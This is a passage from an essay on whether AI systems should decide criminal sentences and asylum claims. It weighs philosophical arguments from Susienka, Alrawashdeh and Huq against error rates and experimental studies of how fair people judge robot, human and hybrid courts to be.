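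Susienka could answer that a hurried judge fails in a duty she was able to fulfill, while a computer can't fulfill it at all. That is true, but if a judge gives a defendant four minutes and never looks up, it doesn't help him that she might have done better on a quieter day. Susienka's argument is therefore at least as good a reason to give judges more time as it is to keep machines out of court.

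Susienka's supporting objection that computers judge people by statistics about others is weaker. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a patient who hears that 90 percent of people like her survive an operation has learned something useful about her own prospects. The imagined machine would also read the whole file, including anything unusual about the person. As Huq notes, a computer can use individual evidence, and people often rely on generalisations.

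Susienka's argument applies to asylum more easily than the argument about censure does, because a claimant's life may depend on the result. She writes about judges, doctors and citizens, who have duties to particular people because of their roles, and an asylum officer has a similar role. A claimant who has described how soldiers tortured him might reasonably want the person who decides to have heard it. Others are tired of officials' questions and might find it easier to describe a rape to a machine. An office could also have a person listen and a machine decide. Susienka would presumably say this isn't enough, since the listener wouldn't bear the weight of the decision, but many claimants might care more about being heard.

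Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall despite the loss, and that people whom the courts have treated with prejudice might prefer it. She wants the public to discuss where to draw the line, and leaves open how many mistakes we should accept to keep a human deciding.

### Does a judge need to know what pain is?

Another argument concerns what a judge has to understand. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, a short competition essay, argues that a computer could state moral facts but never grasp their full weight. People know that torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain. Applied to courts and asylum offices, the argument goes like this:

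1. A judge must grasp how bad prison is, and an asylum officer how bad persecution is.
2. Nobody can fully grasp this without having felt things like pain, fear and loss.
3. A computer has never felt anything.
4. Therefore, it lacks an understanding that these decisions require.

One objection is that few judges have spent a night in a cell, and few asylum officers have been tortured. A defender could reply that they have all been frightened, ill or far from home, and can imagine something worse. But people often imagine wrongly, and an officer who is sure he would remember the date of his own arrest may disbelieve a claimant who can't remember hers. If experience matters so much, former prisoners should make the best sentencing judges, yet courts hardly ever seek them out.

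The argument has a bigger problem here, since a judge's experience is valuable largely because it helps her judge well, and the imagined machine already judges better. It may have learned what prison is like from thousands of prisoners' accounts, as a doctor who has never had cancer learns about it from patients. It still wouldn't feel anything for the man it sentenced, but anyone who calls that an injustice is returning to Susienka's argument.

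Alrawashdeh distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as refereeing a match. She counts judges' decisions as derivative because judges apply laws that others made. She thinks there may be good reasons to leave derivative decisions to computers if a person accepts responsibility for them. This would give computers too large a role in sentencing. A judge who decides how far youth excuses a theft is partly writing the rule, because the law gives her no formula. Alrawashdeh does say that the line between original and derivative decisions is often blurry.

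Experience of suffering is relevant to only part of an asylum decision. It may help an officer judge whether repeated beatings or the loss of a livelihood are serious enough to count as persecution, but it doesn't help her find out whether the police are looking for the claimant.

### The people whom human judges would wrong

All three arguments concern what a human decision gives to the person who receives it, but they leave out the people who receive a wrong one. Suppose an asylum office decides 10,000 claims a year, and 4,000 of the claimants would face persecution if they went home. Officers wrongly refuse 10 percent of these 4,000, which is 400 people. A machine would wrongly refuse 5 percent, or 200, without granting more claims by mistake. If the office keeps its officers because it believes that claimants deserve a human decision, 200 more people a year return home to face prison,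 torture or death than if the machine decided.

The case for the machine can be put in the same form as the others:

1. A state should not jail people or send them into danger by mistake if it can avoid this at a reasonable cost.
2. The machine would make fewer of these mistakes.
3. The loss of a human decision is a reasonable cost.
4. Therefore, the state should let the machine decide.

The dispute is about the third premise. For asylum it seems very hard to reject, because it would be strange to tell the 200 that they must face torture so that the other 9,800 could feel seen by somebody. The second premise is secure only because the thought experiment assumes it. A real asylum office would have to decide without being able to measure the gain, though it could describe the loss.

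For sentencing, the answer is less clear even within the thought experiment. If the machine's sentences are closer to what offenders deserve, some offenders will be spared months or years of undeserved prison, which is a large benefit. But if part of what an offender deserves is censure from someone who means it, a computer's sentence lacks that censure even when its length is right. People who accept Duff's theory and people who see prison mainly as a way to prevent crime will disagree about how much that matters.

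If claimants could choose who decides, those who wanted a human officer could have one, and those who cared only about accuracy could have the machine. This is attractive if they know the error rates. Without a lawyer to explain them, a frightened man may choose the officer because she has a kind face, and double his risk of a wrongful refusal. These cases would also take up officers' time, so other people may wait longer.

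### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq argues against a general legal right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its advocates. Article 22 of the European privacy law grants a limited form of this right. Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right and finds that none justifies it: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons about the individual, and wider effects on society.

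Huq's main example of human discretion doing harm comes from American federal courts. Judges used to follow binding sentencing guidelines, which he calls a very elementary algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court let judges depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The racial disparities are strong evidence against the judges, but the differences between judges are weaker evidence, because sentences can be consistent and still too harsh.

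Huq also discusses a case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Most people who hear the story conclude that everyone needs such a person. Huq answers that one error doesn't show that a system is bad, and that human reviewers may add more errors than they remove. He would rather spend the money on testing the whole system.

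Testing wouldn't help someone like Taylor if she were the only one who knew what was wrong with her file. She needs a way to correct it, as the trade unionist did. But if the machine judges better than a human, she could give it the right facts and have it decide again. Her story supports a right to see and correct one's file more clearly than a right to a human decision.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the tool would have to avoid relying on flawed data and meet the industry's ordinary performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports his view and predicts that the public may one day demand decisions by AI. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement.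 They reply that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good answer to someone who counts only prediction errors, but it doesn't show that those considerations justify 200 wrongful refusals.

Huq also limits his proposal to predictions, including those used in bail and sentencing. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he didn't expect machines to make well in the foreseeable future. So he isn't recommending that a computer choose a whole sentence, and his arguments would support that only if someone built a machine like the imagined one.

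His treatment of wider effects is the least satisfying part. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that a judge needs a conscience so that she can refuse a result that is legally correct but unacceptable. A sufficiently good machine might recognise such results too. But a government that wants to enforce an unjust law through human judges needs thousands of them to cooperate, and some will stall or resign. If it controls the machine, it may have to change only one program, however well that program judges today.

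Huq recognises that machine decisions make state power easier to use. He replies that other institutions could provide the necessary checks, and that such concerns don't give any individual a right to a human decision. He is correct about the right, but a country could still keep human judges as a safeguard for everyone, as some countries keep juries, without believing that each defendant is better off with a human judge.

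### Do people think a robot court is fair?

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to compare human and computer judges. Each participant read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one, he loses a dispute over a refund for a $2,500 camera. In another, he is denied bail on a marijuana charge. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter after a bank teller in poor health had a fatal heart attack during his robbery.

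The stories varied in three other ways. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the text described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't, and a hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The reasoning behind the decision was either easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7.

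| Change in the story | First study: 1,710 people, all three stories | Second study: 5,086 people, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second study, holding a hearing and reasoning clearly added a total of 0.582 points to perceived fairness, almost exactly what was lost by using an algorithm instead of a human. An algorithm that did both therefore seemed about as fair as a human who did neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A human who did both still seemed fairer, so the finding matters most where people now get no hearing.

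The gap in the first study was about 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. These differences between the stories could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a much wider gap for sentencing. Oddly, participants rated the algorithm that sentenced John to fifteen years higher (about 4.4 points) than the human arbitrator who refused his refund (about 3.6). They may have been partly rating whether John deserved to win.

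To find out why people preferred the human in the bail story, Chen and colleagues asked participants what they believed about the decision-maker. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3 percent. The belief that the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and the feeling that John had had his say for only 2 percent. This analysis depends on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't test. If it is roughly right, most of the explained gap comes from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness, which a better machine could remove. Nearly 30 percent remains unexplained and might reflect a moral objection like Susienka's or unfamiliarity.

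Later studies tested human judges who use AI. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 7,651 participants, who saw AI judges as less fair than human ones. Overall, this gap disappeared when a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, even if the judge barely examined the case. It disappeared completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated a combination of the two about the same as a human judge.

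Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, also found that people regard automated public decisions as fairer when they come with reasons. One of the decisions they studied was where in a country to settle refugees.

People's preferences also depend on how researchers ask. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment on redistributing money, more than 60 percent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to make the decision. Yet they rated people's decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Their ratings depended mainly on how much they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness.

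A court has good reason to care about such ratings because it needs people who lose their cases to accept the result. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler also suggests that people obey the law more readily when officials seem to treat them fairly, though Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this. Even if seeming fair doesn't make people more likely to obey the law, a defendant who leaves court feeling that nobody gave him a fair chance has suffered a harm that a decent court would want to avoid.

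But people's sense of fairness can be mistaken. If a survey found that people trusted male judges more than female ones, a court should try to change their minds rather than dismiss its female judges. Also, the participants in these experiments were judging a stranger's case from a short story. An asylum claimant who had to choose between a kind officer and a more accurate machine might answer differently.

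The results on human review are the clearest reason not to rely on fairness ratings alone. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan for a tool that recommends rulings on unemployment benefits, meant to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each recommendation, and the state agency would investigate if the referee revised it. A referee with five minutes and a reason to avoid an investigation can hardly bear the weight of a decision in Susienka's sense, but the public might well rate the procedure as fair because a person had signed the ruling.
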